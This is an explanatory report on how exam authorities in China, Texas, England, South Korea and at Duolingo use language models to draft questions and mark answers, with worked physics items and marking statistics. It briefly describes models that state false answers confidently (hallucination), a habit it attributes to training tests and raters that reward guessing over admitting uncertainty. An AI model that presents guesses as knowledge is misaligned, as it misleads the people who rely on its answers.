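# Language models as writers and markers of high-stakes national exams: safety and fairness

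## How a national exam is written, marked and checked

A national exam is a test that a public authority sets for everyone seeking the same school certificate, university place or professional licence, under the same conditions and marking rules. Specialists write the questions, markers mark the answers, and officials turn the marks into grades, ranks or pass-or-fail results. Exam authorities have begun to use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for parts of this work. China's "AI + Education" Action Plan of April 2026 makes it national policy to use them for both writing questions and marking answers. Whether this is safe and fair depends largely on steps that candidates never see.

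### What makes an exam high-stakes

The gaokao, China's university entrance exam, is the standard example of a large national exam. About 12.9 million people registered for it in 2026, down from 13.35 million a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *12.9 mln Chinese students to participate in annual college entrance exam* (2026).

An exam is high-stakes when the result has serious consequences for candidates and they have few ways to make up for a bad one. Places at Chinese universities are less scarce overall than they once were. Caixin Global's *Fewer Students Are Taking China's College Entrance Exam* (2026) gives a gross admission rate of 80.21% for 2025. But that figure includes shorter associate degrees as well as bachelor's degrees, and families compete for the bachelor's places, especially those at the better universities. The college entrance exam is also held only once a year, except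 that some provinces offer a second sitting of the foreign-language paper under the education ministry's admissions rules, the *2024年普通高等学校招生工作规定* (2024). A candidate who is ill on the day of the Chinese paper must accept the result or wait a year.

Candidates compete by rank within their own province, and their scores are very close together. In Heilongjiang, in the north-east, 5,092 candidates in the physics stream scored 610 or more in 2026 and 6,580 scored 600 or more (孙, 2026, *我省2026年普通高考成绩一分段统计表公布*), so almost 1,500 people fell within ten marks, out of a possible 750. Scores were even more crowded lower down, where 13,336 candidates scored between 500 and 549, or about 267 for each mark. Losing one mark on one essay can lower a candidate in that range by a couple of hundred places. The newspaper Henan Daily (河南日报, 2026, *河南高考分数段统计表公布 452728人冲上本科线*) advises candidates to look at their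 rank before their score when they choose universities, because scores vary with the difficulty of the paper while the rank that a university admits stays fairly steady.

The high stakes give people a reason to steal the questions. The ministry's rules put the questions, the reserve questions, the answers and the scoring guides under state-secrets law. South China Morning Post's *Why armed China police and extraordinary security surround key national gaokao exam* (2024), drawing on the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that a small group of senior teachers goes to an isolated site, such as a military facility or a prison, about three months before the exam. They have no internet, can call their families only on a supervised landline, and leave after candidates have sat the exam. Prisons print most of the papers. Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) reported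 that the ministry warned families before the 2026 exam about advertisements claiming that AI can predict the questions.

### From test plan to printed paper

Testing specialists use the word "item" for an exam question together with everything needed to mark it. This section follows two items through the process. The first is an invented physics question: "A ball is thrown straight up. Ignoring air resistance, what is its acceleration at the highest point?" The options are (A) zero, (B) 9.8 m/s² downwards, (C) 9.8 m/s² upwards and (D) it depends on the speed of the throw. The key is the answer recorded as correct, here B. The wrong options are called distractors, and a good one attracts candidates who make a particular mistake. Option A, for example, attracts those who confuse acceleration with speed, which is zero at the highest point.

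The other item is a real one from the 2026 Chinese exam paper in Jiangsu province. It asked for an essay about how a person's understanding of a word changes, as 杨, 王 and 程 (2026) reported in *“四评制”确保公正*. An essay is a constructed response, an answer that the candidate writes or speaks instead of choosing from a list. The marker uses a rubric, the written rules for what earns each mark. A rubric for this essay might reserve the top band for candidates who connect the change in the word to a change in themselves.

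English exam boards publish more than the Chinese authorities about how they produce a paper. Cambridge OCR described its process in June 2026. Work starts 18 months to two years before the exam with a blueprint that sets out which parts of the syllabus and which skills the paper will cover. An author uses the blueprint to write the questions and a draft mark scheme (the English name for a rubric), and a second specialist works through the draft with the author. Reviewers then check the typeset paper. One of them, the "candidate proxy", attempts it as a candidate would, and a marker uses the draft scheme to mark the proxy's answers. Subject specialists check maths and science papers for accuracy, and the board signs off the paper 6 to 12 months before the exam. AQA, another English board, follows much the same process. *Making up an exam* (Gilbertson, 2022) lists six stages, from planning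 to final approval, for more than 500 papers.

These checks are thorough, but mistakes still get through. In *Inside the exams factory*, a 2025 account of the English system, Dickens counts 65 errors in the content of question papers in 2024. The boards found 21 of them before the exam, 7 during it and 37 afterwards. In 2017, the exam board OCR mixed up the Capulets and the Montagues in a question on *Romeo and Juliet*.

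A proxy can notice that the ball question has a wrong key. What an adult specialist cannot tell anyone is how many eighteen-year-olds will fall for option A. For that a board needs pretesting, which means trying items on real test-takers before the items count. Suppose 1,000 students try the ball question and 620 choose B. Its facility, the share who answer correctly, is 0.62. Its discrimination is a measure of how strongly success on the item goes with success on the rest of the test, usually a correlation:

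r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ and M₀ are the average scores on the rest of the test among students who got the item right and wrong, s is the spread (standard deviation) of those scores, and p is the facility. If the students who chose B average 58 on the rest, the others average 50, and the spread is 15, discrimination is about 0.26, which is usually high enough to keep the item. A value near or below zero suggests that something is wrong with the question or its key.

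Pretesting makes exam items harder to keep secret, since everyone who tries an item has seen it. Some American admissions tests deal with this by including unscored items in live papers, so that candidates cannot tell which ones count. The production steps that Cambridge OCR and Gilbertson describe include no trial on students, and question writers locked away for three months have little chance to run one. China's exam authority promised to keep the overall difficulty of the 2026 gaokao stable, according to 澎湃新闻's *教育部教育考试院：今年高考杜绝偏题怪题，保持总体难度稳定* (2026). Without trial data, keeping that promise depends on the setters' judgement of what candidates will find hard.

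Finally, the board assembles the exam from items that together match the blueprint and have a sensible spread of difficulty. It also checks that no question gives away the answer to another.

### Marking

A scanner can mark the ball question against a stored key, but the essay needs many human markers. *分数如何“不差分毫”* (施, 杨 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Beijing recruited 1,714 markers in 2026 and Jiangsu more than 2,700.

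The rubric has to be finished before marking starts. 新华网's *走进2026年高考评卷点* (2026) describes how senior examiners at Peking University, one of Beijing's marking sites, read the setters' sample answers, trial-mark a batch of real ones, draft detailed scoring rules and revise them over three rounds of discussion. During trial marking in Tianjin, the maths team found more than ten ways of solving its long problems and wrote a separate scoring method for each. Cambridge OCR also settles its final mark scheme only after the exam, once senior examiners have looked at a sample of responses. In both countries, the rubric stays a draft until examiners have read what candidates wrote, because even good setters do not foresee every reasonable answer.

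Marking is blind. Software cuts each scanned answer sheet into separate questions, replaces the candidate's details with a random number and sends the pieces to markers in shuffled order, so no marker sees a whole paper. Two markers score the essay independently. 新华网 describes the procedure in Guizhou province. If the two scores differ by no more than a permitted amount, the candidate gets the average. If they differ by more, a third marker scores the essay and the system averages the two closest scores. If those two are still too far apart, the essay goes to a panel of experts.

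In an invented example, two markers of a 60-mark essay can differ by up to 5 marks before a third is brought in. Scores of 46 and 50 are averaged to 48. Scores of 42 and 52 go to a third marker, and if that marker gives 50, the candidate gets 51, the average of the two closest scores. That is four marks more than the average of the original two, or roughly a thousand places in the ranking at 267 candidates per mark. The procedure protects candidates from one eccentric marker, but much less from two who make the same mistake, because their scores agree and no third marker reads the essay.

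England relies more on spot checks. Its roughly 72,000 markers mostly mark single questions on screen, and at random intervals the system gives them a "seed", an answer that a senior examiner has already marked. A marker whose score differs too much from the senior examiner's has to stop and retrain. Chinese marking centres also check their markers, and experts sample their work daily. In Jiangsu and Chongqing, people still give the marks, but the centres also use AI tools that monitor the scoring data in real time.

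### From marks to results

Once the marks are in, the exam board can calculate facility and discrimination for every item from all candidates' marks, whereas pretesting covers only a few items. This item analysis is often the best chance to find a faulty question in time to act on it. English boards look at performance on each question when they set grades, and Cambridge OCR holds a fuller review in the autumn, after candidates have their results.

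The next step is to set the cut scores, the marks that separate a pass from a fail or one grade from the next. Henan's 2026 cut scores for bachelor's programmes were 419 in the physics stream and 459 in the history stream (樊, 2026, *河南2026年高考分数线公布*). The province bases them on the number of planned places, so they reflect competition for places more than candidates' competence. If everyone had scored ten marks higher, the cut scores would have risen by about ten. In an exam that licenses doctors or lawyers, the cut score is supposed to mark the least that a safe practitioner must know, however many candidates reach it. English school exams fall between the two. Panels of four or five senior examiners start from statistics about the year group, then read scripts close to the proposed boundary to check whether the work matches last year's standard.

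Gaokao candidates sat their first paper on 7 June 2026. Henan opened its results service on 25 June, and candidates there had until 6 p.m. on 27 June to ask for a check. Such a check probably covers less than many candidates assume. In Shanxi province, according to the city news site Taiyuan News (太原新闻网, *6月26日至27日考生可申请成绩复核*, 2026), officials confirm that the answer sheet belongs to the candidate, the scan is complete, every answer was marked, the marks add up, and marks in certain optional subjects were converted correctly. These checks do not include rereading the essay, so if two markers both undervalued it, their average stands. In England, a school can ask the board to review the marking itself and can then appeal, although appeals change few grades. Dickens counts 2,655 appealed grades out of 6.8 million in 2024, of which 705 changed.

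### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable to the extent that the candidate would get the same result from a different marker, or on a different but equivalent paper. Ofqual, the English exams regulator, has measured the part that depends on markers by comparing the grades candidates received with those a principal examiner would have given. Dickens reports that the two grades matched 96% of the time in maths. In English language and literature they matched about half the time, though most grades were still within one grade of the principal examiner's, and a single mark near a boundary can change a grade. These figures give a sense of how much human markers disagree about essays, and any machine marker has to be judged against that level of disagreement rather than against perfect agreement.

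Validity is how far evidence supports a particular use of a score. For example, if a physics exam is worded so densely that weak readers fail it, its results may be very repeatable but still be a poor basis for choosing engineers.

Automated essay marking, which is much older than language models, ran into this gap. The American researcher Ellis Page built a system called Project Essay Grade in the 1960s, and the testing company ETS began using its e-rater program on a business-school admissions test in 1999. In such systems, engineers choose features that a computer can count, such as the length of the essay, the rarity of its words or the number of grammatical errors. They then weight the features so that their sum matches the marks people gave to a set of sample essays as closely as possible. The same essay always gets the same mark, so on one measure reliability is perfect. But the features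 are only indirect signs of quality. Longer essays tend to get better marks because good writers tend to have more to say, and a candidate with nothing to say can gain marks by padding an essay with long words.

### What a language model is

A large language model works without a list of features. It calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next in a text, adds one of them, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers. The developer first adjusts these by having the model predict an enormous body of writing (pretraining), then adjusts them further with examples and ratings of good answers (post-training). The model learns what essays and distractors look like from the vast number of both that it has processed, not from definitions. It can therefore mark an answer against a rubric and give reasons,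 or write a finished item and its key from a syllabus topic, often with no special training for that exam.

It can also produce a false answer as fluently as a true one, which researchers call hallucination. In May 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). They argue that pretraining leads to such errors even when the training text contains none. A model can learn the patterns in spelling, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of them wrong. Post-training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but most of the tests that developers use give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a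 blank, so guessing can raise a model's score, as it can a student's. Human raters add to the problem because they often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Hallucinations had become less common by early 2026, according to the summary of an international safety review in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, but their answers may show little of it. A model that drafts the ball question and records the wrong option, A, as the key can still explain clearly and in detail why the acceleration at the top is zero.

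## Where exam authorities let language models write or mark

An exam authority can use a machine for a task as small as finding a newspaper article for a reading question, or as large as deciding the mark on an essay that no person will read. The table lists the options in order of how much work is delegated, from least to most.

| Job | What people still do | Where it happens | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
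| Finding source material | Write the item | Chinese school tests | Language models |
| Drafting items | Edit and approve the item | Duolingo English Test; planned in South Korea | Language models |
| Checking human marks | Give every mark | Gaokao in Guangdong, Jiangsu and Chongqing | "AI" of an unstated kind |
| Second marker | Give one of the two marks and settle large gaps | American business-school admissions test from 1999 | Older essay-scoring software |
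| Sole marker | Mark only the answers sent to them | Most written answers in Texas school tests; Duolingo English Test | Scoring programs trained on human marks |

The order is rough, because writing and marking carry different risks. Editors and reviewers can catch a bad draft before candidates see it, but when a machine is the sole marker, a bad mark goes straight into the result unless something prompts a person to look. It therefore helps to ask whether a person checks each piece of the machine's work before it counts. It also helps to ask what kind of machine it is, because officials and companies use "AI" to mean chatbots, older essay scorers and sometimes simple statistics, and evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

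### China's action plan

China's Ministry of Education and four other government bodies issued the "AI + Education" Action Plan on 2 April 2026. In the plan's only sentence on exams, part of a point about running the education system, they undertake to promote intelligent item writing, test assembly, invigilation and marking. The English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), may give readers a narrower idea because it renders the first of these uses as "intelligent essay topic generation". The Chinese word, 命题, is the ordinary one for setting exam questions of any kind.

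The ministries did not name the gaokao or any other exam, and they did not say whether a person must approve a machine's question or mark. Their term "intelligent" could mean a language model or much older software. A province could comply by letting a chatbot suggest reading passages for a mock exam.

The safety clauses come in a separate point on AI in education generally. They call for graded security standards, a review mechanism to keep what education models generate "positive" and "healthy", and tests covering algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications. They also call for registration, monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, to prevent fraud, academic cheating, exam-driven "rat races" and leaks of private information. None of the clauses specifically addresses whether machine marks are accurate or treat different groups of candidates alike. The ministries require AI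 applications to be "trustworthy", which a regulator could read as covering both, but someone would still have to write standards for accuracy and equal treatment.

In August 2026, an industry association published three standards for education models, as 光明网 reported in *我国发布三项教育大模型团体标准* (2026). They cover matters such as evaluation measures, data ethics and who is responsible when an AI teaching assistant is involved. They are aimed at teaching products and schools, and give provinces little guidance on testing marking systems.

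A language model built for exam authorities is still a research project. On 1 June 2026 the national office for education research invited bids on eleven exam topics (全国教育科学规划领导小组办公室, *2026年度全国教育科学规划教育考试研究专项申报公告*, 2026). One is a dedicated large model that exam bodies can run on their own machines, with security controls, software agents for their main tasks, and pilots. The office expects to fund one project per topic, for two to three years. The model project gets 350,000 yuan (about $50,000), which might pay for a study and a pilot but not for training a large model from scratch. Another topic, with 100,000 yuan, covers risks to fairness in exams in the digital age. On that timetable, its findings will arrive in 2028 or 2029, two years or more after the ministries made intelligent marking national policy.

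### AI in the 2026 gaokao

There is no public evidence that a language model wrote any question in the 2026 gaokao. In *权威发布！2026年高考命题与组考总体情况* (2026), the education ministry's examinations authority (教育部教育考试院) says its staff prepared the papers by analysing data, holding discussions, sitting in on lessons and sending out questionnaires. It mentions smart technology only for guarding the papers and watching the exam rooms.

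That silence is weak evidence on its own, since the authority keeps the details of question setting secret. The working conditions are better evidence, because setters isolated without the internet cannot use an online chatbot. They would need a model on a machine inside the compound, which is presumably why the research call is for one that exam bodies can run privately.

Teachers who write ordinary school tests have fewer restrictions. *AI技术如何赋能高质量试题命制* (侯, 于 and 刘, 2026) recommends that they use AI to collect material, build scenarios and draft a framework for a question from a detailed prompt, then refine the wording and make the judgements about values and context themselves. It also argues that many school tests look good to a subject specialist but measure poorly, because the people who write them have never learned about facility, discrimination or validity. These teachers have good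 reason to want help, but they are also badly placed to notice the same faults in a machine's draft.

The use of AI in marking is less clear because the official statements do not quite agree. *大“申”说辟谣丨高考要用AI改卷？假的* (2026), published two days before the exam by the official rumour-debunking service 中国互联网联合辟谣平台, responded to a claim that AI would mark Guangdong's papers. The provincial exam authority called the claim false and said people had confused AI monitoring of exam rooms with AI marking. It said AI would be used only for this monitoring, and two people would mark every written answer independently.

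At an open day at the same authority's marking centre on 17 June, its deputy head, Gao Lei, said it had introduced AI to help check the quality of the scoring, alongside double marking by people (林, 2026, *广东高考评卷引入人工智能技术辅助质检*). According to both statements, people give the marks, so the rumour was still wrong. But a family that read only the denial would have believed that AI had no part in marking.

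How much this matters depends on what the checking software does. Jiangsu and Chongqing also use AI checks, but only Chongqing's have been publicly described in any detail. Li Ya, a vice-dean at Southwest University, which hosts the marking centre, told Xinhua that the system tracks each marker's scoring curve, comparing recent marks with the marker's earlier ones and with those of colleagues. Software can do this from the marks alone, without reading the essays. A system that reads the answers, works out its own marks and flags human marks that differ is close to being a second marker, because its marks determine which candidates get another look. Neither 林 nor 杨 and colleagues, who reported on Jiangsu, explain which kind of system those provinces use.

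Some of what is called "AI" may also be ordinary marking software. It is not obvious that Chongqing's system does much more than Shandong's, which officials describe without mentioning AI in *山东省教育招生考试院负责人详解如何严格把控2026年高考评卷质量* (邢, 2026). In Shandong, two separate programs score the multiple-choice answers and check each other. People mark everything else, while the system monitors how fast each marker works, how their marks are distributed and how often their scripts need a third opinion. Inspectors pay particular attention to scripts with full marks or zero.

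*AI技术全程护航2026年高考考务工作* (每日新闻摘录, 2026), posted on the web portal Sina on 9 June, claims that an AI-assisted scoring system verified the key marking points in written answers. It cites no source for this, and a disclaimer states that an AI model generated the text. None of the official accounts from Guangdong, Jiangsu, Chongqing, Shandong or the national authority describes such a system. *当高考遇见AI* (中国网, 2026), a government planning researcher's survey of AI around the 2026 gaokao, lists security gates, exam-room monitoring and help with university applications, but nothing in marking. The Sina claim is unconfirmed and deserves very little weight.

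The same researcher praised the rule for AI monitoring of exam rooms, under which software flags suspicious behaviour and a person makes the final decision. Guangdong's marking checks seem to follow the same pattern. Under this arrangement, nobody reviews what the software fails to flag.

### Provincial exams and iFLYTEK

The largest claims for machine marking in Chinese exams come from the company that sells it, iFLYTEK (科大讯飞). 科大讯飞's *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report to investors, says its scoring technology is used in more than 40 exam projects, including high-school and university entrance exams, school achievement tests and postgraduate entrance exams. More than 13 provincial projects use a version that covers every subject and question type.

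These numbers would place China far along the scale if the software's marks counted, but the company does not say whether they do. A "project" could be an exam in which software gives the final mark, one in which it checks people's marks, or a trial that affects nobody's result.

Machine marking in China is older than language models, so a large number of projects does not show that language models are doing the marking. *语音评测技术助力英语口语教学与评价*, by 魏, 吴 and colleagues at iFLYTEK, dates the country's first use of automatic speech scoring in a formal English speaking exam to 2009. By 2016 the company was leading a state-funded consortium to build a robot that could win a university place through the gaokao. 陈 (2016) reported that marking software from this programme had already been tried in other exams in Anhui and Hunan. The software had to learn the scoring standard that teachers had set for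 the essays.

The company is still strongest in speaking tests. It says it has 100% of the market in the areas where an English listening and speaking test counts towards the gaokao score. Within the gaokao system, these tests are where a machine's mark is most likely to count towards a candidate's total, but a market share for equipment and services does not show who gives the final mark.

iFLYTEK has also moved into item writing. It sells a package for public-sector personnel exams that includes help with drafting questions as well as scoring, and it worked with eight provinces on this package in 2025. It does not report how many machine-drafted questions, if any, reached candidates.

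Exam authorities have also tried language models on work that comes after the exam. In *生成式人工智能分析工具在高考评价中的应用* (2024), 许 and 范, one of whom works for Tianjin's exam authority, gave the chatbot Kimi the question paper and candidates' answer sheets from a city's 2023 history exam. Working with Kimi improved the analysis of the paper, made feedback faster and better targeted, and helped with setting cut scores. But Kimi made overly broad judgements, missed relationships between the historical sources, and sometimes gave wrong conclusions or wrong reasons. Newer models are much more capable, so the error rate from 2024 is not a guide to today's. The choice of task is more informative, because people can discard a poor analysis of a past paper without harming any candidate. A member of Guangdong's exam authority also co-wrote 苏, 杨 and colleagues' *生成式人工智能赋能高考数学考试评价研究* (2026), which studies generative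 AI for evaluating gaokao mathematics papers.

### Texas

Texas has gone further than any Chinese province has publicly confirmed going. The state measures pupils and schools with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), and high-school students normally have to pass some of these tests to graduate. A 2023 redesign added many more written answers, and the Texas Education Agency began using an automated scoring engine that December.

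The method is hybrid marking, in which an automated engine marks most answers and people mark a selected share. People first marked about 3,000 sample answers, and the engine learned to reproduce their marks. In live marking, it estimates its confidence in each score. When the agency introduced the system, it planned for people to mark about a quarter of the answers, including those the engine scored with low confidence and a random sample of the rest. The engine alone would mark the other three quarters.

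Texas officials distinguish the engine from generative AI such as ChatGPT. The engine can only score answers, and it does not keep learning from those it marks. The Texas case is therefore poor evidence of how a general-purpose chatbot would perform with a rubric, though it is more useful for understanding how the public reacts when a machine marks most of an exam.

The agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year. It planned to hire fewer than 2,000 temporary markers in 2024, compared with about 6,000 the year before.

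School districts soon objected. In the first round of machine marking, about eight in ten written answers in one high-school English exam scored zero, compared with about a quarter the previous spring. The agency pointed out that many of the autumn candidates were resitting an exam they had already failed. That could explain much of the increase, but comparing two such different groups cannot show whether the engine marked too harshly.

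Dallas's school district later asked for about 4,600 tests to be marked again, and more than 40% received a higher score. A district sends back the answers it thinks deserve more, so this figure greatly overstates how often the original marks were too low across the state. It does show that rescoring is worthwhile, and that students whose school does not ask for it may be left with a score that is too low.

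Several districts also sued in 2024 to stop the state from publishing school ratings, partly because of the automated scoring. An appeals court sided with the state in 2025. A law passed that year will replace STAAR with three shorter tests from the 2027–28 school year.

### England

Ofqual said in April 2024 that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work, because the rules require human judgement in marking decisions. It also warned that a sole AI marker could introduce bias and inaccuracy, and that people might be unable to see how it reached a mark.

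The position allows many uses of AI, such as checking human marks or helping to train markers. But it is unclear how much human judgement it requires. A person who approves a thousand machine marks an hour is formally involved but exercises very little judgement. To enforce the rule, a regulator would have to decide how much of an answer a person must read, and whether that person should see the machine's mark first.

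### Duolingo and South Korea

The Duolingo English Test automates more of its writing and marking than any of the school exams here. It is a private test that people take at home on a computer, mainly to show universities that their English is good enough. Duolingo uses language models to draft passages and questions, which people review before use. Scoring programs trained on human ratings mark the speaking and writing. People review recordings of the test sessions for cheating.

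Duolingo's business depends on this arrangement. Candidates can sit its test on any day, so it needs a huge stock of questions to keep individual questions from circulating, and it promises results within about two days. A national exam that everyone sits at the same time needs only one new paper and perhaps a reserve. Duolingo's candidates can also retake the test fairly soon or choose a competitor that the university accepts, so a machine's mistake does less harm to them than to gaokao candidates, who can't go elsewhere.

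South Korea is considering using language models to draft questions for its national entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test, but not to mark answers. The test is mostly multiple choice, so scanners already do the marking. In November 2025 the English questions were so hard that only about 3% of candidates reached the top grade, and the head of the institute that sets the exam resigned. A ministry review found that the setters had replaced 19 of the 45 English questions while preparing the paper, far more than in Korean or mathematics.

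In February 2026 the education ministry announced that it would develop an AI system to generate English passages and try it on a mock exam first. With a supply of fresh passages at a chosen reading level, setters would not have to search for texts under time pressure. But they would still have to predict how many students will get the questions right, which is where the 2025 paper went wrong. The mock exam could help them predict this if the institute compares how students do on machine-drafted and human-written passages.

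The State Bar of California had already used AI-assisted questions in a live licensing exam in February 2025. A later section covers the results.

### Reasons for and against

The case for delegation is mostly that it saves labour. In 2026, Shandong's 720,000 candidates produced 4.32 million papers for about 3,700 markers. With double marking, each marker had on average more than 2,300 papers' worth of written answers to mark in the two weeks between the start of marking and the release of results. Guangdong needed 6,197 markers. Many of these markers are teachers, and their schools have to manage without them while they mark.

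Consistency is the other main argument. Chongqing monitors scoring curves because human markers become stricter or more lenient over the days of marking, often without noticing. A program does not get tired, but it can still be inaccurate, and a language model may give the same essay different marks on different occasions. An authority can measure that variation before the exam by having the model mark the same essays several times.

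Language models can draft many exam questions quickly, which matters a great deal to Duolingo but much less to an authority that needs one paper a year. Such an authority is short of specialists to check the questions, and more drafts give them more to check.

Authorities that refuse mostly do so over responsibility and trust. Ofqual wants a person's judgement behind each mark. The matter is also sensitive in China. When Guangdong denied a rumour about AI marking just before the exam, officials treated the rumour as a threat to candidates' peace of mind. That sensitivity may partly explain why authorities have revealed so little about the AI checks they do use. But if a family learns of a system from a press report after a denial, it has less reason to believe the next assurance.

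Marking by model also carries a technical risk, because if a single model undervalues a particular way of writing, every candidate who writes that way loses marks, whereas one tired marker who is too harsh affects a few hundred candidates. A second run of the same model is likely to repeat the mistake. An authority that discovers such an error can correct the model and re-mark every answer in days, which it could never do with several thousand teachers, but discovering the error depends on people continuing to read a good sample of the answers.

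## Drafting questions with a language model

A language model can draft an exam question in seconds, but people still have to tell it what to write and deal with its mistakes. In *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions*, Ahmed, Kerr and O'Malley (2025) had GPT-4 write 220 multiple-choice questions for a Scottish medical course. Teaching staff could use 22% of them as drafted, edited another 47% and rejected 31%. Newer models seem to make fewer factual errors, but their remaining weaknesses are harder for an editor to see.

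### From specification to edited item

Drafting starts with a specification, which turns one line of the test plan into instructions for a single question: the syllabus topic, the skill, the format and the target difficulty. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that wrote English questions for American schools from specifications like this, covering 755 curriculum standards (*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*). 侯 and colleagues advise Chinese teachers to add the setting of the question, the reasoning behind it and a check on the result.

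Detailed prompts (the written instructions to the model) help it write better questions. *题目自动生成的技术革新与现实挑战* (韩, 王 and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, summarises a study in which researchers took the features of eleven kinds of Chinese reading question from 318 lesson plans and put them in the prompt. Experts rated the resulting questions clearly better than those from prompts without such a structure.

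Target difficulty is harder to specify. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' difficulty labels for questions from a large reading and writing test with how candidates had done. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.578, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. A model that can answer nearly every question correctly may be poor at judging what eighteen-year-olds find hard, so this problem could persist as models improve.

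The setter then supplies source material, such as a textbook chapter, because a model without it draws on everything it was trained on and easily strays off the syllabus. In another study from the Chinese review, 陈欣 and colleagues (2024) split two university computing courses into small knowledge points. For each point, software found the relevant textbook passages and passed them to Baidu's ERNIE-Bot 4.0 to draft items. About 86% of the items were acceptable, with an average facility of 0.67, and narrow knowledge points gave better items than broad ones.

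Next, the model writes more questions than the exam needs. Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, had OpenAI's o3-mini write questions for American college courses one at a time, then used the same model as a judge to label each one good or bad. Their program fed examples of both kinds back into the prompt until it had 20 good questions. In a final round, it dropped any question where the judge disagreed with the answer key and kept the ten the judge rated hardest. The extra questions also make up for repetition. Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, generated 120 questions with Microsoft Copilot to get 25 that covered enough material, because so many were repeats.

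Chen and colleagues' system lists three or four misconceptions to base distractors on before it drafts anything, and it must explain what a student who picks each wrong option is probably thinking. But the misconceptions and explanations are the model's guesses about students. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), language models simulated students answering maths questions. The models' most common wrong answer matched real students' on only about 31–47% of the items, which is at best modestly better than chance.

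Exam authorities have a better source in their old answer scripts. 苏 and colleagues studied answers to question 19 of a 2023 national gaokao mathematics paper. People first annotated solution steps and typical errors, and generative AI then used these annotations to identify strategies and causes of error across a large sample of scripts. The study was about evaluating an exam and did not produce new questions, but a setter who knew how often candidates made each error could build distractors from the most common ones.

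Software can then filter out duplicates. It turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value near 1 means the two questions are about nearly the same thing. This measure catches reworded questions, but it may miss questions that require the same reasoning in different scenarios.

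Chen and colleagues have the model critique its own draft as a hostile reviewer, with a list of specific attacks to try, before any person sees the item. In the main run, 97.8% of 9,074 items passed a commercial AI judge. This pass rate is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because no students answered the questions and, when the researchers gave a sample to AI judges from three other companies, agreement on which items to reject was weak (a kappa of about 0.13).

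The system also did better on multiple-choice items, where at least 98% passed, than on fill-in-the-blank items, where the pass rate ranged from 83% to 97% across five models. A fill-in-the-blank key has to list every acceptable answer. As the researchers added rules to keep wrong answers out of the key, the model began to leave out right ones. In an exam, a candidate could lose a mark for giving a correct answer that the key omits.

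Finally, human editors decide which questions to keep, and they disagree too. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026) asked four experts to rate how suitable 24 questions were for a medical exam. The experts' ratings showed little agreement, both for questions written by people and for those written by a model. One editor's approval is therefore weak evidence of quality, and an exam authority would do better to use several editors with a common checklist.

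### One item, from draft to correction

Suppose a setter wants a physics item for sixteen-year-olds. The topic is motion under gravity, the skill is using one equation of motion, and the format is four options with one right answer. The target facility is 0.6, and each distractor must match a known mistake. The item must not require a quadratic equation, which this invented syllabus teaches later. A model might return the following draft, with B as the key:

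> A student throws a ball straight up at 20 m/s. Ignoring air resistance and taking g as 10 m/s², when is the ball 15 m above its starting point?
> (A) 0.75 s
> (B) 1 s, while the ball is still rising and steadily losing speed
> (C) 3 s
> (D) 4 s

B is correct, but so is C. The ball's height after t seconds is 20t − 5t², which equals 15 when t is 1, on the way up, and again when t is 3, on the way down. An editor who checked only that B was correct would pass the item. Option B is also much longer than the others, and candidates with good exam technique know that the longest option is often the right one. Chen and colleagues' system would catch this fault, because it keeps the lengths of options within 20% of one another. Finding the time from the height also requires solving a quadratic equation, which the specification rules out.

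The editor can fix all three faults by asking about a different moment. The key is now C:

> A student throws a ball straight up at 20 m/s. Ignoring air resistance and taking g as 10 m/s², how long does the ball take to reach its highest point?
> (A) 0.5 s
> (B) 1 s
> (C) 2 s
> (D) 4 s

A candidate who divides g by the speed gets A. One who uses the average speed of 10 m/s instead of the starting speed gets B, and one who calculates the time for the whole flight gets D. The new item is probably easier than the draft, perhaps too easy for the target, but the editor cannot be sure without trying it on students.

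Real drafts have similar faults. In Ahmed and colleagues' set, one question asked about the immune response to a chest infection before the students had studied the respiratory system. Another asked which diabetes drug was the right first choice "according to UK medicine legislation", though no legislation specifies this. GPT-4 also sometimes used "all of the above" as an option, even though the prompt banned it.

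### Templates

Long before language models, developers generated items from templates, which are fixed questions with gaps that a program fills. For the ball question, the program could vary the speed v and calculate the key as v/g and the distractors as g/v, v/2g and 2v/g. Specialists check the template once and can then trust every version, as long as they have considered which values of v to exclude. At 10 m/s, for instance, options A and C would both be 1 s.

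Templates are better when an authority needs many versions of a calculation with reliable answer keys and roughly equal difficulty. However, the versions are so alike that a candidate who has practised one can do them all. Language models are better at producing reading passages, realistic scenarios and questions on topics that have no template, but each new item needs its own check.

Researchers can also combine the two methods. Sayin and Gierl, whose work 韩 and colleagues summarise, used structured prompts to generate 12,500 items with GPT-3.5, each asking which sentence did not belong in a passage. Experts accepted all six items in a sample, and these worked well with students, averaging 0.62 for facility and 0.43 for discrimination. But six items is a very small sample of 12,500, and a fault affecting one item in twenty would probably not have shown up in it.

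### How model-written items do with real students

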